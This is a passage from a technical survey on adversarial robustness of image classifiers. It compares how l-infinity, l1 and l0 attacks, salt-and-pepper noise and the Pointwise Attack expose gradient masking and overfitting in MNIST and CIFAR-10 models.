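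Tramèr and Boneh describe their data as much simpler than real data. They use the theorem to support the hypothesis that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with similar properties. The theorem makes a conflict on natural images plausible but does not prove that one exists.

Some l-infinity robustness always carries over to l1, because the l-infinity size of a perturbation never exceeds its l1 size. A model that withstands every l-infinity change up to 8/255 therefore also withstands every l1 change up to 8/255, but that is less than a three-hundredth of the usual l1 radius of 12. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses conversions of this kind to extend its l2 results to l1 and l-infinity attacks, with radii that can differ by a factor of up to √d. For CIFAR-10, an l2 guarantee at 0.5 would cover l-infinity changes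 only up to about 0.009. The paper's analysis gives no such guarantee for l0 attacks, because a single change of unlimited size can cause many errors. In images, the box constraint rules out changes of unlimited size.

A classifier can withstand changes of unlimited size if they are few. *Binary Classification Under l0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) studies data in which every feature is weak. If a classifier simply adds up the features, a single unlimited change can ruin the result. The paper's classifier instead works out how strongly each feature supports either label, drops the k strongest contributions on each side, where k is the number of features the attacker may change, and adds up the rest. As the number of features d grows, its accuracy under attack approaches that of the best classifier without an attack if k is of a lower order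 than √d, but no classifier beats guessing if k is of a higher order.

The example shows roughly where √d comes from. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200, and an attacker who changes a feature from 1 to −1 lowers the sum by 2 without creating an outlier. Bringing the mean to zero therefore takes 100 such changes, and 100 is the square root of d = 10,000. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so 100 is not a sharp cut-off here.

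Truncation, which drops extreme values, also works in related settings. *Robust Classification Under l0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) first filters out features that are not robust, and *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training to get close to the best possible robust error. These results weaken the case that models must be vulnerable to changes in a few values. They do not contradict Theorem 1, because an l-infinity attack moves all the weak features slightly and leaves no outliers to drop.

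### Threshold filters on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh also examined the first layer of an MNIST network trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Filters in this layer normally compute weighted sums over small patches of the image. In this network, all but three had very small weights. Each of the other three had one large weight, so it responds to one pixel at a time and computes either ReLU(a(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a(x − 0.7)), where x is the pixel's value, a is a positive constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

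The first type of filter responds to a pixel as follows:

| Pixel | Value | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| White, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4a | a |
| White | 1 | 0.7a | a |

An l-infinity attack of radius 0.3 can't switch this filter on at a black pixel or off at a white one. Salt noise turns black pixels white, which switches the filter on, so a white speck in the background produces the same output as a white pixel in a pen stroke.

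The arithmetic of concentrated weights also applies to the network that Maini and colleagues trained on MNIST, which has filters of 5 by 5 pixels. A filter with a single nonzero weight reacts a fifth as much to the worst l-infinity change as a filter of the same Euclidean length with 25 equal weights, and five times as much to the worst l1 change. This probably helps explain why such networks are sometimes no more robust in l1 than undefended ones, and sometimes less robust.

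Gradient attacks miss the weakness because the filter makes the gradient zero at black pixels, so a tiny change to one has no effect on the loss. An l1 budget of 10 spread evenly over 784 pixels raises each by only 0.013, far below the threshold of 0.3. The attacker could raise at most 33 black pixels past the threshold, and the gradient gives almost no information about which ones to choose. Salt-and-pepper noise does not use the gradient and takes black pixels past the threshold by turning them fully white.

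Pepper differs from salt because the filter has gradient a at a white pixel, so a gradient attack can find which parts of a stroke to erase. The masking therefore mainly hides the damage that salt can do. It doesn't affect l-infinity attacks of the size used in training in the same way, since they can't push a black pixel past the threshold anyway. So the network's l-infinity score can be reliable while its l1 score under the same kind of attack is much too high.

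Two kinds of evidence support this account. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around test images along two perpendicular directions, one found by PGD and the other by the Pointwise Attack. The loss rose in sudden steps, as expected if the network applies thresholds. Maini and colleagues found many single-weight filters in their l-infinity-trained network and none in the networks they trained against l1 or l2 attacks. Of the three, only the l-infinity-trained network withstood gradient attacks in other norms much better than decision-based ones.

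But Maini and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and gradient masking. A network with more of them can do better against decision-based attacks than a network with fewer. Their presence is a warning sign, but counting them cannot replace running a decision-based attack.

Thresholding works on MNIST because so few of its pixels are grey. The thresholds equal the training radius and 1 minus the training radius, and almost no pixel values lie near them. CIFAR-10 has no such gap. If its values were spread evenly, about 6%, or 190 per image, would lie within 8/255 of any threshold, and an l-infinity attack could push them across it. A threshold would also discard shades that the classifier needs. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, gradient-based l1 attacks caused more errors than the Pointwise Attack on every model, so there was no sign of the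 same masking.

### Evidence from natural images

Without threshold filters, l-infinity robustness could still fail to carry over because training never covered the other attacks. Croce and Hein's *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) checked how far the attacks overlap in practice and found that none of the adversarial examples PGD produced within the l1 limits also lay within the l-infinity limits, or vice versa. This doesn't show that one kind of robustness harms the other.

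*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) tested this more directly by applying SparseFool, an attack that looks for changes to a few pixels, to a CIFAR-10 network trained at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The attack still succeeded on every image, and the paper calls the effects of l1 and l-infinity perturbations "somehow" mutually exclusive. But the median share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.27% (about 13 pixels) without such training to 2.44% (about 25 pixels) with it. The l-infinity training therefore made the sparse attack harder, which should not happen under a strict conflict like that of Theorem 1.

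More recent work suggests that l-infinity training may change which l1 attacks succeed. In *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran l1 attacks with a cap on the change to any single value. On ordinary models, every attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less, so large changes to a few values were mostly unnecessary. On two l-infinity-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, l1-APGD kept less than 95% of its success even at the loosest cap, 64/255.

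This pattern would be expected if l-infinity training removes much of the weakness to small, widely spread changes and leaves more of the weakness to large ones. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's gradient-based l1 attack, fits this explanation less well, because its success on the ImageNet model did not fall under a cap of only 4/255. The pattern may therefore be due as much to how l1-APGD searches as to what the models learned.

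## Few-pixel tests of models trained for l-infinity or l2 robustness

In the first test, on MNIST, l-infinity training made a network easier to fool with large changes to a few pixels. Most later tests on CIFAR-10 found a modest improvement or no clear effect.

### Six classifiers on MNIST

In 2018, Schott and colleagues compared six classifiers of handwritten digits:

- an ordinary convolutional network (CNN);
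- a binary CNN, which rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image;
- the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3;
- two "analysis by synthesis" (ABS) models of their own design, one of which also rounds pixels.

The nearest-neighbour classifier labelled 96.9% of clean test images correctly, and the others at least 98.5%. Schott and colleagues ran two few-pixel attacks on each, the salt-and-pepper search and ten runs of the Pointwise Attack. They reported the median number of changed pixels needed for an error and the accuracy when the attacker may change 12 pixels:

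| Model | Noise, median | Noise, accuracy at 12 | Pointwise, median | Pointwise, accuracy at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 44 | 91% | 9 | 19% |
| Binary CNN | 44 | 88% | 11 | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 88% | 10 | 34% |
| l-infinity-trained | 13.5 | 56% | 4 | 0% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 95% | 22 | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 96% | 36.5 | 82% |

The l-infinity-trained network did worst in every column. Its median of 13.5 changed pixels corresponds to a noise density of roughly 3.4%, because about half of all hits on a black-and-white image change nothing. The ordinary CNN's median corresponds to 11%. The Pointwise Attack made the l-infinity-trained network misclassify half of the images by changing 4 of 784 pixels. The l1 size of a change never exceeds its l0 size, so this network's accuracy is also at most about 50% at l1 radius 4 and about 0% at l1 radius 12.

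The gap between the two medians indicates how many of the noise's changes were unnecessary, about four fifths for the ordinary CNN. The ratio of the medians varies from 3.4 for the l-infinity-trained network to 16 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, so no fixed factor converts one result into the other. The nearest-neighbour classifier's median under noise is almost four times the ordinary CNN's, but their medians under the Pointwise Attack are about equal. The two ABS models also change order between the two attacks. The salt-and-pepper search correctly identified the weakest model but was a poor guide to the order of the rest.

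The first-layer thresholds in Mądry's l-infinity-trained network let salt noise through, but they don't fully explain why it did worse than the ordinary CNN. The binary CNN also applies a threshold to every pixel, and the Pointwise Attack had to change 11 pixels to fool it. In the l-infinity norm, the binary CNN matched Mądry's network in median distance (0.34), although its accuracy at radius 0.3 was lower (64% against 88%). So on MNIST a network can gain a good deal of l-infinity robustness without becoming easier to fool with a few pixels. The concentrated weights of Mądry's network are a more likely cause of its worse result.

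The experiment also produced a clear sign of gradient masking. On Mądry's network, the l2 version of PGD found adversarial examples at a median l2 distance of 4.8, while the Pointwise Attack found them at 1.9, although it is designed to minimize l0.

### How the ABS models classify

An ABS model contains a separate generative network for each digit, which learns to draw that digit from a short list of numbers called a code. To classify an image x, the model searches for the code z with which each network best reproduces x. It then compares the results. Leaving out constants and a final rescaling, the score of digit c is

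max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ],

where G_c(z) is the image that the network for c draws from z, ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, σ is a constant, and K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes. The digit with the highest score wins.

This formula suggests why scattered noise does so little damage. Suppose salt noise turns a black pixel white, and let g be the value that one of the networks draws there. Its squared error at that pixel goes from g² to (1 − g)², an increase of 1 − 2g. If the codes stay fixed, the correct digit's lead over a rival, measured in squared error, therefore shrinks by

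2 × (rival's value − correct digit's value).

A white speck in the empty background, where both networks output black, raises both errors by 1 and leaves the correct digit's lead unchanged. A speck helps the attacker only where the rival digit has ink and the correct digit has none, and it then reduces the lead by at most 2, so most random specks don't help. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses Euclidean distance has the same property, which would explain why it also did so well against random noise and so much worse against an attack that kept only the useful specks.

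The search for codes makes it impractical to compute gradients through an ABS model. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give the models an unfair advantage in tests. To compensate, they ran many gradient-free attacks and one attack designed for ABS, but that one targeted l2 distances. The approach also had trouble outside MNIST, as a preliminary CIFAR-10 version classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

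In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) later attacked both models with l0-RS, a random search guided by the model's scores. They used 100 test images, a limit of 12 pixels, and five runs of 10,000 queries per image. The attack raised the error rate to 55% for ABS and 51% for Binary ABS. For the Pointwise Attack, they quote error rates of 31% and 23%, whereas the accuracies of 78% and 82% in the 2018 table imply 22% and 18%. Both pairs are far below the error rates under l0-RS, and the difference is too large to be explained by the small sample.

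Even so, the ABS models failed on only about half of the images, whereas the weaker Pointwise Attack fooled the ordinary CNN on 81% and Mądry's network on all of them.

### Whether this counts against the defence

Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry's defence "overfits" the l-infinity metric. Its defenders can answer that it was never claimed to provide l0 robustness. Its threat model on MNIST allows a change of at most 0.3 per pixel. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes the CIFAR-10 version as allowing changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 to any number of pixels. Turning four black pixels white exceeds both limits, so the few-pixel errors do not break the defence.

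This answer is right about what Mądry and colleagues claimed, but it doesn't settle whether someone should use the network. A user who replaced an ordinary MNIST classifier with the defended one would have lost some protection against stray white pixels, and the l-infinity score doesn't show this loss. The purpose of the l-infinity limit also matters. Schott and colleagues wanted a classifier whose errors make sense to people, and a digit with four specks on it is still easy to read.

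Even within the l-infinity norm, the network's lead depended on the radius. At 0.3, the radius used in training, it classified 88% of images correctly, compared with 77% for Binary ABS. But its median distance was 0.34 and Binary ABS's was 0.44, so Binary ABS is more accurate at a slightly larger radius.

### The same attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2019, Croce ran the same four few-pixel attacks on models for both datasets, using 500 test images for each. The Pointwise Attack and CornerSearch do not use gradients, while PGD₀ (an l0 version of PGD) and SparseFool do. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with a limit of 15 pixels on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10:

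| Dataset and training | Pointwise | CornerSearch | PGD₀ | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 25.6 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 41.2 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 1.6 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 96.0 |
| MNIST, l2 | 73.0 | 55.4 | 34.0 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 15.2 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 57.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 28.6 | 10.8 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 37.6 | 13.8 | 25.4 | 60.6 |

On MNIST, l-infinity training raised few-pixel accuracy under SparseFool from 41% to 96%, but CornerSearch fooled the same network on every image. Since an error found by any attack counts, the correct figure is 0%. The high scores under the two gradient attacks are consistent with gradient masking.

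On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training raised accuracy under all four attacks, though only barely under SparseFool. Under the strongest attack in each row, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 10.8%, too much to be chance with 500 images. This happened even though accuracy on clean images fell from 88.4% to 79.9%. With the same attacks, l-infinity training therefore had opposite effects on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which fits the threshold-filter explanation for MNIST.

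Training against l2 attacks helped on both datasets, but much more on MNIST, where the lowest accuracy rose from 3.6% to 34%. A plausible reason is that the usual l2 radius on MNIST allows some few-pixel changes during training, while the usual radius on CIFAR-10 allows almost none.

In these tests, training for l-infinity or l2 robustness did not give strong protection against few-pixel attacks. A network that Croce trained directly on l0 attacks kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than three times that of the l2-trained one. In 2022, Croce and colleagues ran l0-RS with a 24-pixel limit on a newer l2-trained CIFAR-10 model, and its accuracy fell to 14.3%.

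In the same test, a model trained against l1 attacks kept 19.0%. When the attack was limited to 24 colour values instead of 24 pixels, the l2-trained model kept 36.6% and the l1-trained model 61.7%. Changing 24 mid-grey values to black or white uses up the customary l1 budget, while changing 24 whole pixels can use three times as much. The l1-trained model thus did much better when the changes were about as large in l1 as those it had trained on. This is some of the most direct evidence that l1 and l0 robustness are related, and it shows that an l0 result can depend heavily on whether the limit counts pixels or values.

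### Why other CIFAR-10 tests reached different conclusions

Croce concluded that l-infinity training does not help against few-pixel attacks, despite the rise from 2.2% to 10.8%. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard likewise called the change slight, although l-infinity training nearly doubled the number of pixels their attack needed. These conclusions are compatible with the numbers, because the training makes a measurable difference but the resulting network still fails after changes to a very small part of the image.

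The size of the improvement in the SparseFool test is uncertain because the attack is far from optimal. On the same ordinary network, Modas and colleagues also ran the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that can be extended to several pixels. It needed a median of about 2 pixels, compared with about 13 for SparseFool. Some of the increase after l-infinity training could therefore be due to SparseFool becoming worse at finding the right pixels, rather than greater robustness.

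Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, found that l-infinity training made practically no difference to attacks limited to ten pixels. Their evolutionary attack succeeded on 85% of images against an ordinary network and 86% against one with l-infinity training. The same training cut the success of an l-infinity attack of size 10/255 from 83% to 57%. With one pixel, the evolutionary attack succeeded more often against the trained network than the ordinary one (22% versus 12%), and with five pixels less often (66% versus 73%). But they used only 100 images, so a difference of ten percentage points between two models could be chance, and the experiment cannot rule out an improvement as small as the one Croce measured.

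Kotyan and Vargas also tested networks with other designs, including CapsNet, which had no adversarial training. The ten-pixel attack succeeded on only 57% of images against CapsNet. In this test, network design mattered more for few-pixel robustness than l-infinity training did.

The choice of baseline matters even more in the experiment by Galloway and colleagues. They swapped randomly chosen colour values within CIFAR-10 images, which scatters noise over the image without changing its overall distribution of values. With 26% of the values swapped, the accuracies were

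- 15.4% for a large undefended network;
- 31.7% for Mądry's network, which has the same design and l-infinity training;
- 63.1% for a four-layer CNN trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

L-infinity training doubled the accuracy compared with the same design trained without it. Galloway and colleagues stress the comparison with the small CNN, which makes the defended network look fragile. But the two networks differ in much more than their training, and the small CNN has only 0.4% as many weights. The small CNN also did not become the more accurate of the two until about 11% of the values, or 340 per image, had been swapped, which is far beyond a few-pixel attack. Galloway and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack that chose up to 1% of the values, and it succeeded about equally often against the small CNN (26.9%) and Mądry's network (28.4%).

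Their MNIST experiment is closer to the theory. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s under single-step l-infinity attacks of size 0.25, then turned the pixels with the most extreme weights white. Changing about 20 pixels reduced its accuracy to chance, while an undefended linear model held up. They chose the pixels using the weights of the adversarially trained model and of another model with a strong weight penalty, so the comparison probably makes the undefended model look more robust than it is. Still, the adversarially trained model failed in the way that a model with concentrated weights should.

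### Tests of current models

Most of these models are now old, and developers of newer ones have had little reason to run few-pixel tests. Scionis and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the available benchmarks do not cover sparse robustness, so a model can rank highly even if no one has measured its sparse robustness.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) fills part of this gap with tests on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and five ImageNet models, four of them adversarially trained. One of the four is an XCiT, a type of transformer, with l-infinity training. When Sparse-RS could change 50 of the image's 50,176 pixels, about a thousandth, it failed to fool the XCiT on 40.3% of images. A stronger gradient-based attack reduced this to 30.5%, so the model still failed on about seven images in ten. When Croce and colleagues ran their attack on two undefended ImageNet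 networks in 2022, also with 50 pixels, only 1.8% and 4.2% of images survived. The networks have different designs, so the training may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large and in the same direction as on CIFAR-10.

Robustness scores from older attacks also look too high when compared with those from newer ones. On the nine RobustBench models, PGD₀ and another established attack, σ-zero, gave robust accuracies 1.8 to 5.8 times as high as those from sparse-AutoAttack, a stronger combination of three attacks.

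Gradients can be misleading on these models too, though the evidence is less dramatic than on MNIST. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the attack on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks changed the 0.1% of pixels that the gradient ranked as most damaging. On average, changing one of these pixels slightly increased the correct class's lead.

Image size complicates comparisons between datasets. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested traffic-sign classifiers on 32-by-32-pixel images, whereas earlier work had used 224 by 224. Sparse-RS succeeded significantly more often on the smaller images, which the paper attributes to there being fewer pixels to search. ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so a random search with the same number of queries may miss more errors on ImageNet and make those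 models look more robust than they are.

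## Salt-and-pepper noise as one test of l1 robustness

Schott and colleagues used the salt-and-pepper search in 2018 to measure l0 robustness, by finding how few pixels must change to fool a classifier. By 2020 the search was also part of an l1 evaluation, mainly because evaluators had few alternatives. They wanted a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking, and Croce and Hein could name only one designed for the l1 norm, with published results only on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh used the Pointwise Attack for this check in 2019. Maini and colleagues used both the Pointwise Attack and the salt-and-pepper search a year later, and they published separate scores for each attack, which show how much the noise contributed.

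They justified the borrowing by pointing out that the l0 ball lies inside the l1 ball of the same radius.

### The design of the evaluation

Maini and colleagues took the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and set the l1 radius at 10 for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. They ran three attacks on every model:

- An l1 version of PGD with 100 steps. At each step it picks a random number k between 5 and 20, moves the k values with the largest gradients by equal amounts, and returns the result to the allowed set.
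- The salt-and-pepper search from Foolbox.
- The Pointwise Attack, also from Foolbox.

Each attack had 10 random restarts, and a misclassification counted only if the perturbation's l1 norm was within the radius. An image counted as robust only if it survived every restart of every attack.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so the combined score can be well below the score under the strongest single attack. On an l2-trained MNIST model, PGD left 51.1% of the 1,000 images correctly classified and the two l0 attacks left more than 80% each, but only 43.4% were classified correctly under all three. At least one l0 attack therefore succeeded on 77 images where PGD had failed.

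Maini and colleagues estimate that using up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% across all their models, and they found that restarts especially helped attacks that don't use gradients. When they re-evaluated one of their MNIST models with fewer attacks and a single run of each, its l1 accuracy was 74.8% instead of 65.0%.

### Scores for each attack

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for models trained against attacks in one norm and for a model trained with MSD (multi steepest descent) against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together.

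| Dataset and training | No attack | l1 PGD | Salt-and-pepper | Pointwise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 99.1 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, l2 | 99.2 | 51.1 | 96.4 | 83.3 | 43.4 |
| MNIST, l1 | 99.3 | 74.6 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 70.0 |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3 | 70.4 | 89.1 | 70.7 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 83.3 | 16.5 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 90.2 | 49.2 | 74.2 | 62.4 | 46.6 |
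| CIFAR-10, l1 | 73.3 | 69.1 | 35.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 53.0 |

In six of the eight rows, accuracy is 19 to 47 points lower under PGD than under noise. The exceptions are the l-infinity-trained MNIST model, where accuracy is the same under both attacks, and the l1-trained CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy is far lower under noise. Each of these two models also has the lowest combined score on its dataset.

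### When noise beats a gradient attack

At the same radius, PGD can use any perturbation that salt-and-pepper noise can produce, and it also has the model's gradients, so it should find at least as many errors. If the noise causes more errors, PGD has missed some that were easy to find, and its score reflects the attack's failure more than the model's robustness.

The l1-trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 69.1% of images under PGD and 35.5% under salt-and-pepper noise, so on at least 336 of the 1,000 images the noise caused an error within the radius and PGD did not. Relative to clean images, PGD lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the noise lowered it by about 38. Testing with PGD alone would have given a robust accuracy of 69%, but the combined figure is 7.9%.

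The noise test is less clear for the l-infinity-trained MNIST model. Its accuracy under PGD and under noise differs by 0.3 points, or three images, which doesn't prove that PGD missed anything. The small gap is suspicious, though, because PGD lowered accuracy by at least 19 points more than noise did on the other three MNIST models in the table. The Pointwise Attack brought accuracy down to 5.3%, so PGD had missed errors on at least 565 images. It missed them because of the threshold filters in networks trained this way.

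The noise can also miss masking. Maini and colleagues trained another MNIST model on l-infinity, l2 and l1 adversarial examples of every training image, a method they call AVG. Its accuracy was 66.5% under PGD, 90.6% under noise and 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise Attack therefore found errors on at least 211 images that PGD had missed. The noise test did not reveal this problem, since accuracy under noise was 24 points higher than under PGD.

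Salt-and-pepper noise clearly exposed one of these three bad evaluations, gave weak evidence of a problem in another and did not expose the third. If the noise beats the gradient attack, something is wrong with the evaluation, but if it loses, gradients may still be masked. The Pointwise Attack exposed all three, so an evaluator who can run the extra queries has little reason to rely on noise alone.

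This also matters when developers choose among candidate models, before the final evaluation. In Maini and colleagues' search over training settings on MNIST, nearly all candidates kept more than 50% accuracy against the gradient attacks alone. Most of the drop below 50% came from the Pointwise Attack. A developer who selected models by their PGD scores could easily have chosen one with masked gradients.

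When the noise beats a gradient attack, we can't tell from that result alone whether the model's gradients are misleading or the attack is poor. Croce and Hein later showed that the l1 versions of PGD in use at the time could not easily reach some parts of the allowed set, because they handled the box constraint only approximately. That weakness alone can't explain the result for the l1-trained CIFAR-10 model, since the same attack beat the noise on every other CIFAR-10 model in the evaluation. Unlike those models, the l1-trained model had trained on the attack.

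### Why training against l1 PGD failed

Maini and colleagues observed that the l1-trained CIFAR-10 model resisted the PGD attack used in its training, but that this resistance did not carry over to other attacks. Its gradients were still usable, since two gradient-based l2 attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and DDN, each fooled it on all but 0.1% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5. One implementation of l-infinity PGD left 29.8% of images correctly classified, while another left 0.6%. This differs from the masking by threshold filters on MNIST, because the CIFAR-10 model seems to have learned to resist particular methods of searching for adversarial examples.

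Croce and Hein saw the same thing when they trained with SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's l1 attack. They also point to another group's l1-trained model, whose robust accuracy fell by more than half under a different attack. They call the problem catastrophic overfitting, meaning that during adversarial training a model continues to resist the training attack but loses its robustness to others. They offer no final explanation, but they hypothesize that standard l1 PGD always changes about the same number of values, so training never covers the rest of the l1 ball.

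A footnote by Tramèr and Boneh supports this. At each step, SLIDE changes a set share of the input values, choosing those with the largest gradients. When they kept that share constant during training, the model overfitted and did not become robust in general. They fixed this by drawing the share at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack (about 15 to 614 values per step on CIFAR-10). They also doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20. The resulting model kept 66.2% accuracy at an l1 radius of about 7.8. The Pointwise Attack found far fewer errors on it than SLIDE did, as it should.

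Maini and colleagues had also randomised the number of values and reported that this reduced masking. But their range of 5 to 20 covers only 0.2% to 0.7% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, and their model still failed. The contrast fits the hypothesis but is far from a clean test of it. The two groups used different networks and radii, and the same range gave a good l1-trained model on MNIST, perhaps because it covers a larger share of an MNIST image's 784 values.

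Training with l1-APGD, which adapts the number of values it changes, is further evidence that l1 training can work on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's version, the attack starts by changing 5% of the values, about 154, and then reduces that number. Their model kept about 60% accuracy at radius 12 under the combined results of five other attacks, including the Pointwise Attack. Maini and colleagues' model kept 7.9% at the same radius.

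*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, reaches a similar diagnosis. It finds that l1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than l2 or l-infinity training, and attributes this to changing only the few values with the largest gradients, which makes the model overfit to sparse perturbations. Jiang and colleagues propose Fast-EG-l1, a training method with a single attack step that avoids the problem in their tests.

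Training against l0 attacks can fail in the same way. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports catastrophic overfitting with single-step l0 attacks and attributes it to the attack choosing poor locations to change. A model trained on changes to the wrong pixels learns to handle those changes but remains vulnerable to changes elsewhere. Random noise picks pixels without using the gradient ranking, which may be why such a crude test could reveal the weakness of the l1-trained CIFAR-10 model.

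### What a high score under noise leaves open

The MSD model on MNIST kept 89.1% accuracy under noise and 65.0% under all three attacks. It therefore classified nearly a quarter of the images correctly under noise but misclassified them under PGD or the Pointwise Attack. The gap is much wider for the l2-trained MNIST model, which scored 43.4% under all three attacks but 96.4% under noise, almost as high as on clean images.

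The noise also doesn't rank the models reliably. On MNIST, MSD scores 7 points below the l2-trained model under noise but almost 22 points above it on the combined score. On CIFAR-10, the noise correctly identifies the two weakest models but greatly understates the gap between MSD and the l-infinity-trained one, which is 10.5 points under noise and 37 points overall.

Even the combined score can be too high. Croce and Hein retested the CIFAR-10 MSD model with l1-AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and got 46.5% instead of the reported 53.0%.

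Salt-and-pepper noise misses many l1 adversarial examples partly because l1 attacks don't need to turn pixels black or white, as Shirian and colleagues showed by capping the change to each pixel value. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, at an l1 radius of only 4, l1-APGD succeeded on 96% of the correctly classified images without a cap and on 93% with a cap of 16/255. Salt or pepper changes a mid-grey value by about eight times that cap.

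They also compared capped and uncapped attacks of nearly equal l1 size on the same network. Without the cap, the largest change was usually well short of a full flip, with a median of 0.31. The cap lowered that median to 0.06 and raised the number of values that effectively carried the change from 37 to 90.

An l0 score can be misleading as an estimate of l1 robustness. Maini and colleagues' MNIST table reuses the ABS models' accuracies from Schott and colleagues' 12-pixel test, 78% and 82%, as approximate l1 accuracies. Both are higher than the l1-trained network's 70.0%, but that network was also tested against PGD. Under the Pointwise Attack alone, it scored 89.1%, though at an l1 radius of 10, which allows slightly fewer full pixel flips than the 12-pixel test.

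### The missing baseline

Maini and colleagues' attack-by-attack tables for MNIST and CIFAR-10 include no undefended model. The l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 16.0% accuracy at radius 12, but without that baseline, readers can't tell whether l-infinity training helped or hurt.

Tramèr and Boneh did test ordinary models. They also used 1,000 test images and discarded any perturbation outside the l1 ball. Their radius was 10 on MNIST and 2,000/255, or about 7.8, on CIFAR-10. They ran SLIDE with 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, the Pointwise Attack, and EAD, a slower gradient-based attack. The last column combines all three:

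| Dataset and training | SLIDE | Pointwise | All l1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, l1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.2 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 19.4 | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 66.6 | 84.7 | 66.2 |

The first two rows show that testing with a single attack can be very misleading. Under SLIDE alone, the MNIST network's l1 accuracy rose from 13% to 67% with l-infinity training. Under the Pointwise Attack alone, it fell from 72% to 15%. With the attacks combined, the two networks are about equally weak, at 12.4% and 12.1%. L-infinity training did make this network easier to fool with a few large changes, as Schott and colleagues had found, but the ordinary network was already about as weak in l1 against an attacker who could use gradients.

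On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training improved the score against every attack and raised the combined score from 0.0% to 16.4%. The 0.0% also partly fills the gap in Maini and colleagues' table. An error within l1 distance 7.8 is also within 12, so Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary network would have scored zero at 12 too. Undefended networks of other designs would probably do little better, in which case the 16.0% is a real improvement over no defence.

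Maini and colleagues' comparison with this earlier work swaps the baseline l1 and l2 accuracies for both the ordinary and the l-infinity-trained MNIST networks. It gives their l1 accuracies as 8.5% and 11.3%, respectively, which wrongly suggests a small gain from l-infinity training.

### Recent practice

Salt-and-pepper noise seems to have disappeared from l1 evaluations published in 2025 and 2026, although it may still appear in some paper's appendix. Shirian and colleagues retested the CIFAR-10 MSD model in 2026 with l1-APGD and SLIDE, which at radius 4 fooled it on 12.1% and 12.8%, respectively, of the images it had classified correctly. They did not use salt-and-pepper noise or the Pointwise Attack. Scionis and colleagues build their evaluations for l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and they judge an attack by how closely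 its results match the true curve of accuracy against radius. The salt-and-pepper search fits this kind of evaluation because it returns a distance for each image, but by that standard it would do poorly on most of the models above.

Recent papers that use salt-and-pepper noise treat it as random corruption. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) groups it with white noise, Poisson noise and blur, and lists PGD and SparseFool separately as attacks. The paper scales every perturbation to 10% of the image's energy, which fixes the perturbation's l2 size but not its l1 size. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues add salt-and-pepper noise to training and test images and compare average losses.

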